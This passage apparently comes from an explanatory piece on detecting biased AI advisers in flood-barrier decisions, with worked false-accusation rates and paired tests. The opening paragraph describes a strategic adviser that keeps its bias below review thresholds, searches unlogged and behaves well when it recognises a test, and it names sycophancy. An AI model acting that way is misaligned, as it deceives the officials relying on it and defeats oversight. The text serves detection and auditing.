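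The other tests apply to both kinds of adviser because they check for shifted inputs, whatever the reason for the shift, but a strategic adviser is more likely to evade them. A sycophantic adviser is trying to please the user and may leave an obvious trail. A strategic one has a reason to keep its bias below the level a reviewer would question, search where nobody logs it, and behave well if it recognises a test. The town can make evasion harder by not announcing its thresholds and by making test requests look exactly like real ones.

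### False accusations

Most flagged models may be honest even when a test works fairly well. Suppose a national flood agency reviews 1,000 models, of which 50 are steered, and flags any with a lean above 1.64. If errors are independent, this flags 5% of the honest models, or about 48. If each steering adviser added a total lean of 2.0 on top of its honest errors, the test catches 64% of the steered models, or about 32.

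| | Steered | Honest | Share of flagged models that are steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 50 | 950 | – |
| Flagged by the lean test | 32 | 48 | 40% |
| Flagged by a second, independent test with the same error rates | 20 | 2 | 90% |

An agency that accused every adviser with a high lean would be wrong more often than right. Requiring a second test would make each accusation much more likely to be correct, but the agency would then miss 30 of the 50 steered models.

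If the agency wrongly assumes that honest errors are independent, the result is much worse. With 16 inputs and a correlation of 0.2, the same threshold flags about 195 honest models and 29 steered ones, so only about one in eight flagged models is steered. The result also depends on how many models were steered to begin with. If 300 of the 1,000 models were steered, perhaps because barrier companies had supplied the advisers, about 85% of the models flagged by a correctly scaled lean test would be steered.

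The second test has to have different sources of error from the first. An adviser with a new and accurate flood survey will use an unusual flood probability. It may also have a high lean and a low m-value, because both measures compare its model with the opinions of people who haven't read the survey. If the agency combined those two tests, it would be too confident in a mistaken accusation. The lean and a set of paired requests are a better combination for detecting a sycophantic adviser, since an honest adviser that has read the survey still has no reason to tell two mayors different things.

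Auditors treat signs of bias with similar caution. Under the standard that IAASA publishes, an indicator of possible bias is a reason for the auditor to reconsider the risks and question the managers' judgements more closely, but it isn't itself a misstatement in the accounts. The standard uses the word "fraudulent" only where the managers intended to mislead.

The town rarely needs to prove intent. If a model has a high lean, the town can replace the adviser's inputs with independent ones and run it again. If the ratio falls from 1.29 to 0.98, the case for the barrier is gone, whether the adviser steered the result or misread a map. Intent matters more when the town decides whether to use the same adviser for its next project, and that decision can wait for more evidence.
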